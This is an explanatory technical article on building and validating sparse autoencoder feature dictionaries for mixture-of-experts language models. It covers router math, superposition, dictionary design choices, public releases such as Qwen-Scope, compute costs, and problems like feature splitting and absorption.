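# Validating sparse feature extractors for mixture-of-experts language models

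## Mixture-of-experts layers, sparse dictionaries and the claims to be tested

A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long vector of numbers. Successive layers modify the vector, and the last layer turns it into a prediction of the next token. These numbers, called the model's activations, encode what the model has computed about the text so far, but people cannot read them directly. A sparse feature extractor is a much simpler network that researchers train on the activations. It rewrites the vector at each token as a short list of active features out of many thousands. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can name, such as French text or a closing bracket.

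Researchers developed these extractors mostly on dense models, in which every token passes through all the parameters. Many recent models are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, has 116.8 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them per token (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

### The mixture-of-experts layer

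Each layer of a transformer, the standard language-model architecture, has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, the running vector for each token. In a dense model, the feed-forward part is a single network. An MoE layer replaces it with $N$ parallel networks, called experts, and a small learned router that selects which experts run.

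For a token with input vector $x$, the router multiplies $x$ by a learned matrix to get one score per expert. A softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$s = W_r x, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_j}}$$

The layer then takes the set $T$ of the $k$ experts with the highest scores, runs only those, and adds up their outputs with weights $g_i$:

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i\, E_i(x)$$

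Every expert outside $T$ has weight zero and is not run. Designs differ in how they set $g_i$ for the selected experts. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) starts from a generic layer in which $g_i$ is $p_i$. The gpt-oss models take the softmax over the selected experts only, so the weights sum to one. According to *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026), gpt-oss-20b normalises the residual stream, scores all 32 experts, picks the top four, applies the softmax to those four scores, runs the four experts and mixes their outputs.

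Suppose a layer has four experts, $k = 2$, and scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. The softmax over all four gives 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03, so experts 1 and 2 run. The gpt-oss rule gives them weights of 0.731 and 0.269. If expert 1 outputs $(1, 0)$ and expert 2 outputs $(0, 2)$, the layer adds $0.731 \times (1,0) + 0.269 \times (0,2) = (0.731, 0.538)$ to the residual stream.

Some models add shared experts, which process every token whatever the router's scores:

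$$y = \sum_{j \in \text{shared}} E_j(x) + \sum_{i \in T} g_i\, E_i(x)$$

Dai and colleagues added shared experts to their design because tokens sent to different experts often need the same knowledge, which several routed experts would otherwise each have to learn. They also split the experts into smaller ones and activated more of them. Activating two of 16 experts allows 120 combinations, while splitting each expert into four and activating eight of the resulting 64 allows about 4.4 billion. Current models vary in both respects. According to *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026), Gemma-4-26B-A4B has 128 routed experts, eight of them active per token, and one shared expert. Qwen3-30B-A3B has the same number of routed and active experts but no shared expert.

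### Superposition, and why neurons are hard to read

A feed-forward network or an expert contains a layer of intermediate values called neurons. In language models, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so trying to interpret a model by looking at which inputs activate each neuron mostly fails.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives one explanation, which assumes that the network represents each property of the input as a direction in activation space and has more properties to represent than dimensions. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. A network can store extra properties along these overlapping directions, but they then interfere: when one property is present, the others appear slightly present too. If properties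 are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, they rarely occur together, and a nonlinear step can filter out the small false readings. In the paper's experiments, a toy network with two dimensions represented five properties as a pentagon when they were sparse enough, but represented only two of them when they were dense.

(The literature calls both the property inside the network and the dictionary entry that should capture it a "feature", which rather assumes the conclusion. It is safer to keep "property" for what the network represents and "feature" for the dictionary entry.)

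*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory and its practice, illustrates the interference with three properties represented by unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When only one property is active, at strength 1, a readout along the other two directions gives −0.5 each, and setting negative values to zero recovers the original activations exactly. When all three are equally active, the vectors sum to zero, so no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no active properties.

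Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two properties lie on perpendicular directions rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both properties even though the directions don't overlap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the same warning and adds that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even without superposition. Finding such features is therefore weak evidence for superposition. The residual stream raises a further difficulty because its coordinate axes have no special status. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing what the model computes.

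The toy networks of 2022 were dense. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) repeated the experiment with toy MoE networks and found that, with total parameters held equal, superposition decreased as the number of experts grew. Properties represented in different experts did not interfere with each other at all. The dense networks reconstructed their inputs somewhat better because they represented more properties.

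Something similar seems to hold in real models. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, trained small classifiers to detect 58 concepts from a handful of neurons in 12 MoE and dense models. Single neurons in MoE experts did markedly better than single neurons in dense networks, and the gap was larger in models that run a smaller share of their experts per token. The method uses the best expert in the best layer, which gives an MoE model many more chances to supply a good neuron. A comparison of OLMoE-1B-7B with the dense OLMo-7B partly addresses this concern, because the two have similar total parameter counts and the MoE model still did better. However, less polysemantic neurons can still be hard to interpret, and the residual stream between layers still mixes many features.

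### From an activation to a list of features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the mixing. It has an encoder, which scores every feature in the dictionary against the activation, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from the few features that survive. In the TopK version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, describe:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

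Here $b_{pre}$ is a learned offset, $z$ holds the strength of each feature, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. (This $k$ is unrelated to the number of active experts.) Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to reduce the squared error $\mathcal{L}$ over many millions of tokens, but this loss does not measure whether the features are meaningful.

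One token can be encoded by hand. Let the activation have three dimensions and the dictionary six features, an expansion factor of two, with $k = 2$. The feature directions are

$$d_1 = (1,0,0),\quad d_2 = (0,1,0),\quad d_3 = (0,0,1),$$
$$d_4 = (0.6,0.8,0),\quad d_5 = (0,-0.6,0.8),\quad d_6 = (-1,0,0)$$

and for simplicity the encoder uses the same directions. The token's activation is $x = (1.5, 0.3, 0.5)$ and the offset is $(0.3, 0.2, -0.4)$.

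1. Subtracting the offset leaves $(1.2, 0.1, 0.9)$.
2. The dot products with the six directions are 1.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.80, 0.66 and −1.2.
3. TopK keeps features 1 and 3 and zeroes the rest. Feature 4's score of 0.80 was almost all interference: 0.72 of it came from its overlap with feature 1.
4. The decoder returns $1.2\,d_1 + 0.9\,d_3$ plus the offset, which is $(1.5, 0.2, 0.5)$. The squared error is $0.1^2 = 0.01$.

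The extractor's whole output for this token is the list "feature 1 at 1.2, feature 3 at 0.9". Extraction repeats the procedure at every position, so a text of 1,000 tokens with $k = 32$ yields 1,000 lists of at most 32 entries each. The dictionary has no access to neighbouring tokens, so the model's attention must already have put any context a feature reflects into the vector. Released dictionaries do the same arithmetic with far more features.

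Transcoders and crosscoders are related to SAEs but have different inputs and outputs. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from that layer's input instead of reconstructing one activation. A crosscoder learns one shared set of features from the activations of several layers or models. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary research note, introduced crosscoders.

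To score reconstruction over a sample of tokens $t$, researchers compare the error with that of a trivial guess, the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \bar{x} \rVert^2}, \qquad \text{explained variance} = 1 - \text{FVU}$$

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is one minus the explained variance; Gao and colleagues report the same ratio as normalised mean squared error. Always guessing the mean gives an explained variance of zero, and a perfect copy gives one. Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, trained small dictionaries on the outputs of individual experts at one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B and reached an explained variance of 0.518. The FVU is therefore 0.482, so the dictionaries fail to reconstruct nearly half of the variance in those outputs. This figure can't be compared with one for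 a dictionary trained on the residual stream, which reconstructs a different vector with a different variance.

### Five claims

People use feature lists to support at least five claims about a model:

1. Reconstruction: the listed features add up to something close to the activation.
2. Replacement: the model behaves the same when the reconstruction takes the activation's place.
3. Meaning: a feature is active when, and only when, its label applies.
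4. Use: the model's later computation depends on the feature.
5. Advantage: the feature does some job, such as detecting or steering a behaviour, better than a simpler method would.

Good scores on the weaker of these claims don't support the stronger ones, as the hand-worked token shows. Suppose that the offset there is also the mean activation. The reconstruction then captures 99.6% of that token's squared distance from the mean. But it returns the mean value exactly in the second coordinate, so it loses all of the token's information there. If a later layer depends only on that coordinate, the model's behaviour can change completely. Variance measures how large a component is, and a small component may matter a great deal. The replacement claim therefore needs its own experiment, usually scored as loss recovered, the share of predictive performance that remains after the swap.

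Successful replacement also doesn't establish what the features mean. Suppose another dictionary contains the direction $(0.8, 0, 0.6)$. At strength 1.5, this single feature gives $(1.2, 0, 0.9)$, the same reconstruction that the original dictionary builds from two features. The model must behave the same way on both because the vectors are identical. If the original features are labelled "French" and "legal text", the single feature would be labelled "French legal text", and neither reconstruction nor replacement can show which division, if either, the model uses. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly and have no structure at all.

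A good label shows that a feature correlates with something in the text. Shi and colleagues stress that the network may not use a feature even if words describe it well. Testing whether it does requires changing the feature and measuring the effect downstream. Even a feature that the model uses may detect a behaviour less reliably than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, so the two have to be compared directly. Conversely, a feature can detect French well even if the model never uses it.

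Measurements support the separation. Gao and colleagues scored their dictionaries on the loss after replacement, recovery of known properties, explanations, and the effects of deleting single features. When they allowed more active features per token, explanations based on token patterns got worse, while recovery of known properties and the sparsity of deletion effects improved until the lists of active features were no longer sparse. They tested GPT-2 small, which is dense, and GPT-4, whose architecture OpenAI has not published, so these results are not evidence about a known MoE model.

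Shi and colleagues propose their own six-level scale, from "some decoder can read the property" to "the account predicts experiments it was not fitted to". They too say that the levels do not form a chain of implications. Their scale includes recovery of the network's true directions, which so far can be tested almost only in toy networks, because nobody knows the true directions in a trained model. The scale omits advantage, because that claim is more about the choice between methods than about the network itself.

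For MoE models, the evidence often supports only the first claim. Bistras and Johnson measured only explained variance, and they list human meaning, loss recovered, causal control and downstream benefit among the things they have not shown.

### What is different about MoE models

An MoE layer offers more places to attach a dictionary than a dense one does. The dictionary can be trained on the residual stream, the summed output of the layer, or the output of each expert before the sum. This choice limits what the features can represent, because the sum does not preserve which expert contributed what. Before the sum, the architecture also constrains each expert's outputs. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, each routed expert has 704 neurons and writes into a residual stream of 2,816 dimensions, so its outputs lie in a subspace with at most a quarter of the stream's dimensions. Bistras and Johnson observe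 that giving a dictionary the identity of the active expert therefore provides information about which subspace to expect before any training. This information may account for part of a good score.

Routing can also make the layer's output change abruptly. In the example with four experts, if expert 3 outputs $(-1, 0)$, it contributes nothing while its score is below 1.0. Raising the score from 0.99 to 1.01 makes it displace expert 2, and the layer's output jumps from $(0.731, 0.538)$ to $(0.458, 0)$. In a dense layer without this kind of switch, a tiny change in input produces a tiny change in output. So when a reconstruction replaces the residual stream ahead of a router, it matters whether the reconstruction error pushes one expert's score above another's, which explained variance doesn't measure.

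The harm from selecting the wrong experts is only partly known. In a preliminary run on Gemma-4-26B-A4B, *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) kept the router's eight experts but gave them equal weights, and perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, rose by 34.4%. With eight experts picked at random, it rose by 2,436%. Selection therefore matters far more than weighting. But a slightly wrong reconstruction would more likely swap one low-ranked expert for another that scored nearly as high, which could raise perplexity much less than random selection does.

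Training a dictionary on a single expert also reduces the data available to it. With eight of 128 experts active, an expert processes on average one token in sixteen. The ten million training tokens that Bistras and Johnson used come to about 625,000 per expert, and a dictionary for one expert can learn only from those. A zero from such a dictionary is also ambiguous, because a feature tied to expert 76 is zero both when the text lacks the property and when the router sends the token elsewhere. Selection alone is weak evidence that an expert contributed, since a selected expert may output a vector close to zero, as Herbst and colleagues point out.

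Researchers disagree about what the data routed to an expert has in common. Herbst and colleagues describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, and label them one by one. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) took the 20 SAE features that best predicted each expert's selection in gpt-oss-20b and grouped them by meaning. If each expert had a single coherent domain, its 20 features should fall into one group. They fell into 11.3 groups on average, compared with about 16.6 for a random draw, which suggests that an expert handles a mix of loosely related or unrelated things. However, the features were grouped using their written explanations, so the count is unreliable if those explanations are wrong, and the validity of SAE features is itself in question.

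## How wide dictionaries for mixture-of-experts models are built

Anyone who trains a sparse dictionary on an MoE model has to decide which vector it takes as input, how many features it has, how many can be active at each token, and what text to train it on. Most recipes come from work on dense models, and builders have applied them to MoE models with few changes.

### Where the dictionary reads

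In the earlier example with four experts, expert 1 added $(0.731, 0)$ to the residual stream and expert 2 added $(0, 0.538)$. A builder can train dictionaries on these contributions separately, on their sum $(0.731, 0.538)$, or on the residual stream after the layer adds the sum. If the stream held $(2, -1)$ before the addition, it holds $(2.731, -0.462)$ afterward.

The sum of the experts' outputs doesn't show what each expert contributed, and in the residual stream, the layer's contribution is also mixed with the outputs of attention and earlier layers. But later layers read only the stream, so a dictionary that captured it perfectly would miss nothing that this position passes on. Alibaba's Qwen team used the stream for *Qwen-Scope* (2026), its suite of dictionaries for dense and MoE models. Andy Arditi also used it for gpt-oss-20b.

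Bistras and Johnson instead trained their per-expert dictionaries on router-weighted outputs. In the example, expert 2's raw output $(0, 2)$ is twice as long as expert 1's but contributes less to the stream after weighting, so training on raw outputs would overemphasize expert 2. Training a dictionary for every expert would also take many dictionaries. Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 48 layers of 128 experts, would need 6,144.

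Where a dictionary reads within a layer also matters. Lasy and colleagues use dictionaries that read gpt-oss-20b's stream before each layer's attention, but the router acts after attention has added its output. The features therefore leave out whatever that layer's attention contributed to the choice of experts. Layer numbering can also be confusing, because the stream before layer 12's attention is the same vector as the stream after layer 11. Neuronpedia, a website that displays dictionary features, lists a gpt-oss-20b dictionary as reading the stream after layer 11. This is probably the dictionary that Lasy and colleagues call layer 12.

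Researchers with the resources to build a dictionary for only one layer usually choose a late one. Gao and colleagues took activations from five sixths of the way through GPT-4 and three quarters of the way through GPT-2 small, reasoning that such layers hold many features but have not yet specialised in predicting the next token.

### How the dictionary selects its features

In an older design, every feature with a positive score is active, and the training loss penalizes the total strength of the features. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero, but it also shrinks those that should stay large, and the builder has to tune it by trial to reach the desired L0. TopK avoids both problems because it keeps a fixed number of features. Gao and colleagues found that it also reconstructed activations better at the same L0.

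However, TopK keeps the same number of features on every token, whether the token needs them or not. BatchTopK fixes only the average. It pools the scores from a batch of $B$ tokens and keeps the $kB$ largest. Suppose a batch has two tokens, $k = 2$, and four features that score as follows:

- token A: 3.0, 2.5, 2.0, 0.1
- token B: 0.9, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1

TopK keeps two features for each token. BatchTopK keeps the four highest scores overall, which gives token A three features and token B one.

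This rule would make a token's features depend on the rest of the batch. After training, builders therefore replace it with a fixed threshold estimated from the scores that survived during training, as *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes. In the example, any threshold between 0.4 and 0.9 gives the same result. As a result, an advertised L0 of 64 is an average over the training text. On a different kind of text, the same threshold may let through more or fewer features.

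*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) compared BatchTopK with TopK on two dense models, GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 of 32, BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error and did less damage to the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the activation. The paper also compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature. On GPT-2 small, BatchTopK did better on both measures. On Gemma 2 2B, it reconstructed better at every L0 tested but preserved the model's predictions better only at the lowest, 16.

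Comparing feature strengths also requires feature directions of equal length. Otherwise, training can halve a feature's strength and double the length of its direction without changing the reconstruction. *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of dictionaries for the dense model Llama-3.1-8B, prevents this by rescaling every direction to length one after each training batch.

### Training text and token count

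A dictionary is unlikely to learn a feature for something that rarely appears in its training text. The Qwen team trained its dictionaries on text sampled from its in-house pretraining data. This text should cover what the models learned, but outsiders cannot repeat the training on it. Lasy and colleagues trained dictionaries for the MoE model OLMoE-1B-7B on text from that model's public pretraining mix.

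Token counts vary widely. Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens for a dictionary of 16 million features. In one of their sweeps, dictionaries of 32,768 features took between 1.7 and 4 billion tokens to converge, depending on the learning rate. Lasy and colleagues used 100 million tokens for four OLMoE dictionaries of the same width, with an L0 of 32, and trained all four in about two hours on a single GPU. An average feature was active on about 98,000 of those tokens ($10^8 \times 32 / 32{,}768$), but a rare feature may have been active on only a few hundred. The dictionaries reconstructed the stream well in the early layers, so a small budget can be enough for reconstruction, but this is weaker evidence that the rarest features had converged.

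### Dead features

With TopK, a feature that never ranks among the $k$ highest contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so training doesn't adjust it and it stays permanently inactive, or "dead". Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead without countermeasures. They also cite an earlier dictionary of 34 million features in which only 12 million were alive.

They used two remedies. They started the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder, so that every feature initially responds to its own direction. They also added a second term to the loss. If $e = x - \hat{x}$ is what the active features failed to reconstruct, the highest-scoring dead features produce an estimate $\hat{e}$ of that remainder:

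$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2$$

Dead features thus receive a training signal from the part of the activation that the dictionary misses. With both remedies, 7% of the 16 million features were dead. *Qwen-Scope* uses the same term with $\alpha = 1/32$ and describes the number of dead features as negligible in almost all of its dictionaries.

The remedies seem to work on MoE models too. Lasy and colleagues measured fewer than 1% dead features at all five layers they examined in gpt-oss-20b. In OLMoE the figure was 4.1% at layer 3 and about 0.5% at three deeper layers. These rates are not directly comparable with Gao and colleagues' 7%, because Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens, while Lasy and colleagues count features that never activate on their evaluation text. Gao and colleagues' definition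 hardly applies to the per-expert dictionaries of Bistras and Johnson, whose entire training run was only 10 million tokens.

### Activations with extreme norms

Some tokens produce activations with far larger norms than the rest. Because the loss squares the error, a few of these tokens can dominate training. Suppose one token in 1,000 has an activation with 100 times the norm of the others, and the dictionary makes the same relative error on every token. If each of the other 999 tokens contributes one unit of squared error, the large one contributes 10,000, which is 91% of the loss.

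Gao and colleagues rescale every activation to length one, which removes the problem but discards the original lengths. The Qwen team drops the extreme activations from the training data. It found them most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, which are dense models, and especially at the first token of a text. A dictionary trained this way has not been fitted to these activations, so its features on those tokens deserve little trust.

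Tokens with unusually strong activations can also appear after the first position. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, a 2025 announcement by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports them in DeepSeek R1, an MoE model with 671 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before answering. They occur towards the end of stock openings such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…", and more than 95% of the model's English reasoning traces begin with "Okay,". A filter that dropped only the first position would miss these tokens, and Goodfire does not say how it handled them in training.

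### Three public releases

The table shows the design of the three releases.

| Release | Model | Layers | Features (expansion factor) | L0 | Activation rule | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire, two dictionaries | DeepSeek R1 | 37, according to the file name | not stated | not stated | not stated | a custom reasoning dataset; OpenR1-Math |
| Andy Arditi | gpt-oss-20b | include 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 | 131,072 (about 45) | 64 or 128 | BatchTopK | not given on Neuronpedia |
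| *Qwen-Scope*, narrow | Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | all 48; all 40 | 32K (16) | 50 | TopK | in-house pretraining data |
| *Qwen-Scope*, wide | Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | all 48; all 40 | 128K (64) | 100 | TopK | in-house pretraining data |

Goodfire trained both dictionaries for the same model, one on general reasoning and the other on mathematics. The general one has more than 24,000 features, judging by the feature numbers in the announcement. Goodfire warns in the model card that its first upload of what it calls the logic dictionary was wrong and that it replaced the file on 17 April. Any feature read from the earlier file needs checking against the new one.

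Neuronpedia's *gpt-oss BatchTopK SAEs* (2025) dates Arditi's dictionaries to September 2025. (Lasy and colleagues credit them to Lin, whom they also cite for Neuronpedia, but link to Arditi's repository.) The repository holds more than one variant, but the Neuronpedia website displays only the one labelled "trainer_0", according to its *fall update*. Features are numbered separately in each training run, so feature 5,000 in one variant is unrelated to feature 5,000 in another, and a study needs to give both the number and the variant to identify a feature.

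*Qwen-Scope* is the most systematic of the three. It covers every layer of seven models, two of them MoE, and the Qwen team intends the dictionaries for practical work such as steering and sorting data. Decode Research's *qwen3-30b-a3b-base*, a listing of dictionaries for that model, gives their sizes as 32,768 and 131,072 features and shows that all of them take the residual stream at the end of a layer as input. The Qwen team trained the MoE dictionaries on the base models, before any training as assistants. Applying them to a chat version assumes that the later training preserved the feature directions.

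### The cost of 131,072 features

The stream of Qwen3-30B-A3B has 2,048 dimensions. The encoder needs one weight for every pair of feature and dimension, and so does the decoder:

$$2 \times 131{,}072 \times 2{,}048 = 536{,}870{,}912$$

One wide dictionary has about 537 million weights, excluding the small offsets. The wide dictionaries for all 48 layers have about 25.8 billion weights in total, which is 84% of the model's 30.5 billion parameters. At two bytes per weight, they take up about 52 gigabytes. The narrow set has about 6.4 billion weights.

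Running the dictionaries takes more computation than their size suggests. The decoder uses only the 100 active features, but the encoder must first score all 131,072. That takes 268 million multiplications per token at each layer, or 12.9 billion over 48 layers. The model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters on each token, so running every encoder takes roughly four times as much arithmetic as running the model.

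At equal expansion factors, the encoders' compute relative to active parameters is similar for the MoE model and the dense Qwen3-8B, so the MoE design does not directly cause the high ratio. With the narrow dictionaries, which have an expansion factor of 16, the MoE model's encoders need about 3.2 billion multiplications, close to its number of active parameters. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, a 4,096-dimensional stream and dictionaries with the same expansion factor. Its encoders need about 9.7 billion multiplications, slightly more than its number of parameters.

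An MoE model may need a larger expansion factor. The Qwen team supplied the 128K width only for its MoE models, to capture finer structure. Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed L0, larger models need wider dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. If the number of properties a model represents depends on its total parameters, an MoE model will need a dictionary that is very wide for the amount of computation the model does, but if it depends on the active parameters, an expansion factor of 16 may be enough. The experiments by Gao and colleagues can't show which is true, because they compared models from the GPT-4 series, whose architecture is unpublished.

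Training compute also grows faster than width. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to converge grew roughly as $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4, where $n$ is the number of features. Going from 32K to 128K features would therefore take about 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Encoding each token also takes about four times as much compute, so the whole run would take nine or ten times as much.

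### Why Qwen-Scope's two widths are hard to compare

*Qwen-Scope* includes a 32K dictionary with an L0 of 50 and a 128K dictionary with an L0 of 100, both at the same layer of the same MoE model. Comparing them does not isolate the effect of width, because any difference in their results could come from the wider dictionary having four times as many features, using twice as many at each token, or both.

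A formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 dictionaries gives an idea of the size of the problem. It predicts the FVU from the number of features $n$ and the L0, $k$:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

Its values for the two released combinations and the two missing ones are:

| | L0 = 50 | L0 = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 features | 0.446 | 0.406 |
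| 131,072 features | 0.390 | 0.349 |

*Qwen-Scope* provides the top left and bottom right combinations. The predicted error falls by 0.097 from the first to the second, with width accounting for a little under 60% of the drop and L0 for the rest. These exact values are unlikely to hold for a Qwen model, but the calculation shows that doubling L0 can reduce the error nearly as much as quadrupling the width, so crediting the whole improvement to width could be badly wrong.

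Keeping only the wide dictionary's 50 strongest features may not repair the comparison, because the features a dictionary learns depend on how many it can use at once during training. Results from Lasy and colleagues on gpt-oss-20b suggest that this isn't equivalent to training with an L0 of 50. They trained classifiers to predict from the active features which experts the router would select. At layer 16, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 being perfect) was 0.400 for the strongest 64 features of a dictionary trained with an L0 of 128, and 0.297 for the dictionary trained with an L0 of 64. At layer 8 the order reversed, with 0.699 for the first and 0.725 for the second.

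Arditi's release allows a test of L0 on an MoE model because its two variants have the same width. Lasy and colleagues found that moving from 64 to 128 active features reduced the FVU at all five layers, for example from 0.232 to 0.191 at layer 16, and improved the prediction of expert selection at four of the five. A clean comparison of widths needs a 128K dictionary with an L0 of 50 or a 32K dictionary with an L0 of 100 on the same MoE model. *Qwen-Scope* includes both L0 settings for its dense models, but only one width per model.

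### What a wider dictionary buys

Wider dictionaries have more features, which allows finer distinctions. Gao and colleagues found that wider dictionaries for GPT-2 small generally did better on all the measures they used. However, what counts as one feature changes with the width.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries of several widths on a small dense model and found that one feature in a narrow dictionary can become several in a wider one, which they called feature splitting. A narrow dictionary had a single feature for base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. A wider one had three, one mainly for letters in such strings, one mainly for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. All four features make sense, and the split revealed something about the model that the researchers had not expected.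 But someone who wants to detect base64 with the wider dictionary has to find all three features and combine them.

Splitting also affects claims about experts, because the number of features associated with an expert depends partly on the width of the dictionary. If a dictionary divides French into ten features, an expert that handles French will appear to respond to ten things. Grouping the features by meaning, as Lasy and colleagues did, reduces this problem if it puts the variants of a feature in the same group.

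Feature absorption is more troublesome because it makes a feature inactive on some inputs that fit its label. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) described it in features that seemed to detect the first letter of a word. A feature for words beginning with S would be active on most such words but not on "short", where a feature specific to "short" was active instead. The specific feature had absorbed the information about the first letter.

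A small example shows why training favours this. The first dimension represents "begins with S", the second the word "short", and the third an unrelated property of the context. The activation for "short" is $(1, 1, 0.5)$, and the activation for another word beginning with S is $(1, 0, 0.5)$. The dictionary can use two features at a time.

1. A dictionary with one feature per dimension spends both places for "short" on the first two dimensions. It loses the third, and the squared error is 0.25.
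2. An absorbing dictionary replaces the second feature with a combined direction, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, and its encoder switches the S feature off whenever the second dimension is active.
3. For "short", the combined feature at strength 1.41 covers the first two dimensions, and the second place is free for the third. The error is zero.
4. For the other word, the S feature and the context feature are active, and again the error is zero.

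The absorbing dictionary therefore has the lower loss, although its S feature misses a word that begins with S. Looking at the texts where that feature is active would never reveal the gap, because they would all fit the label. If three features were allowed at a time, both dictionaries would be perfect and the absorbing one would lose its advantage. A low L0 therefore encourages absorption, and so does a width that leaves room for features as specific as "short". The wide *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries also have a higher L0 than the narrow ones, so their width encourages absorption while their L0 discourages it.

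Chanin and colleagues studied dense models and concluded that changing the width or the L0 would not be enough to solve absorption. Their example gives no reason to think MoE models avoid the problem, since it involves only the loss and properties that occur together. It doesn't show how common absorption is in the gpt-oss or Qwen MoE dictionaries.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found evidence from dense models that ever wider dictionaries do not converge on the model's real units. They inserted features from a wide dictionary into a narrow one. Some improved the reconstruction, which means the narrow dictionary had been missing something. Others were finer versions of features it already had. The researchers then trained a second dictionary on the feature directions of the first, and it broke many of them into parts.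 For example, it split a feature for Einstein into features related to scientists, Germany and fame.

So the narrow dictionaries were incomplete, and the features in the wide ones could be split into smaller parts. The authors concluded that no single width gives the correct set of units and that the choice should depend on the purpose. Someone looking for a specific hazard may want many narrow features, while someone summarising what an expert does may prefer fewer, broader ones. Any claim that the model has a feature for X therefore always depends partly on the dictionary used.

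### Dictionaries that have experts of their own

The dictionaries described above are ordinary ones built for MoE language models. The phrase "mixture-of-experts SAE" can also mean a dictionary that is itself a mixture of experts. Some researchers have trained such dictionaries on dense models to avoid having the encoder score every feature, which takes a lot of compute.

Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, divided a dictionary into $N$ smaller ones, each with its own encoder and decoder. A new router, which has nothing to do with any router in the language model, computes a probability $p_i$ for each small dictionary and runs only the most probable one, $i^*$:

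$$\hat{x} = p_{i^*}\, E_{i^*}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{pre}$$

Here $E_i$ is a TopK autoencoder. Multiplying by $p_{i^*}$ lets training adjust the router together with the dictionaries, and an extra loss term encourages the router to use all the dictionaries equally. In the Qwen example, splitting 131,072 features into 64 groups would leave 2,048 features to score at each token. The encoder would then need about 4.2 million multiplications per layer instead of 268 million, plus a small number for the router. The number of weights to store would stay about the same.

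The Switch SAE design was tested at layer 8 of GPT-2 small on about 820 million tokens. With equal computation, it had a lower reconstruction error than a TopK dictionary and recovered more of the model's predictive performance. It could often match the TopK error with about a tenth of the computation, but at equal width it did slightly worse.

Duplicated features probably explain part of that loss. If French sentences go to several groups, each group needs its own feature for French. Mudide and colleagues counted features whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with another feature's. They found none in TopK dictionaries, but 5 to 10% of features in Switch SAEs met this threshold. Duplicates inflate the number of features and complicate experiments, since deleting one copy removes the feature only on tokens that the router sends to that copy's group.

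In *Beyond Redundancy*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) attribute the duplicates to using only one group per token. Their Scale SAE runs two or more groups and picks the highest-scoring features across them, so a French feature in one group can combine with a legal feature in another. It also subtracts the average encoder vector within each group and amplifies what remains, which makes the features more distinct. On GPT-2, also at layer 8, running several groups greatly reduced the share of near-duplicates. At an L0 of 16, amplification cut the remaining share by more than half. Overall, they report 99% less redundancy than existing designs of this kind.

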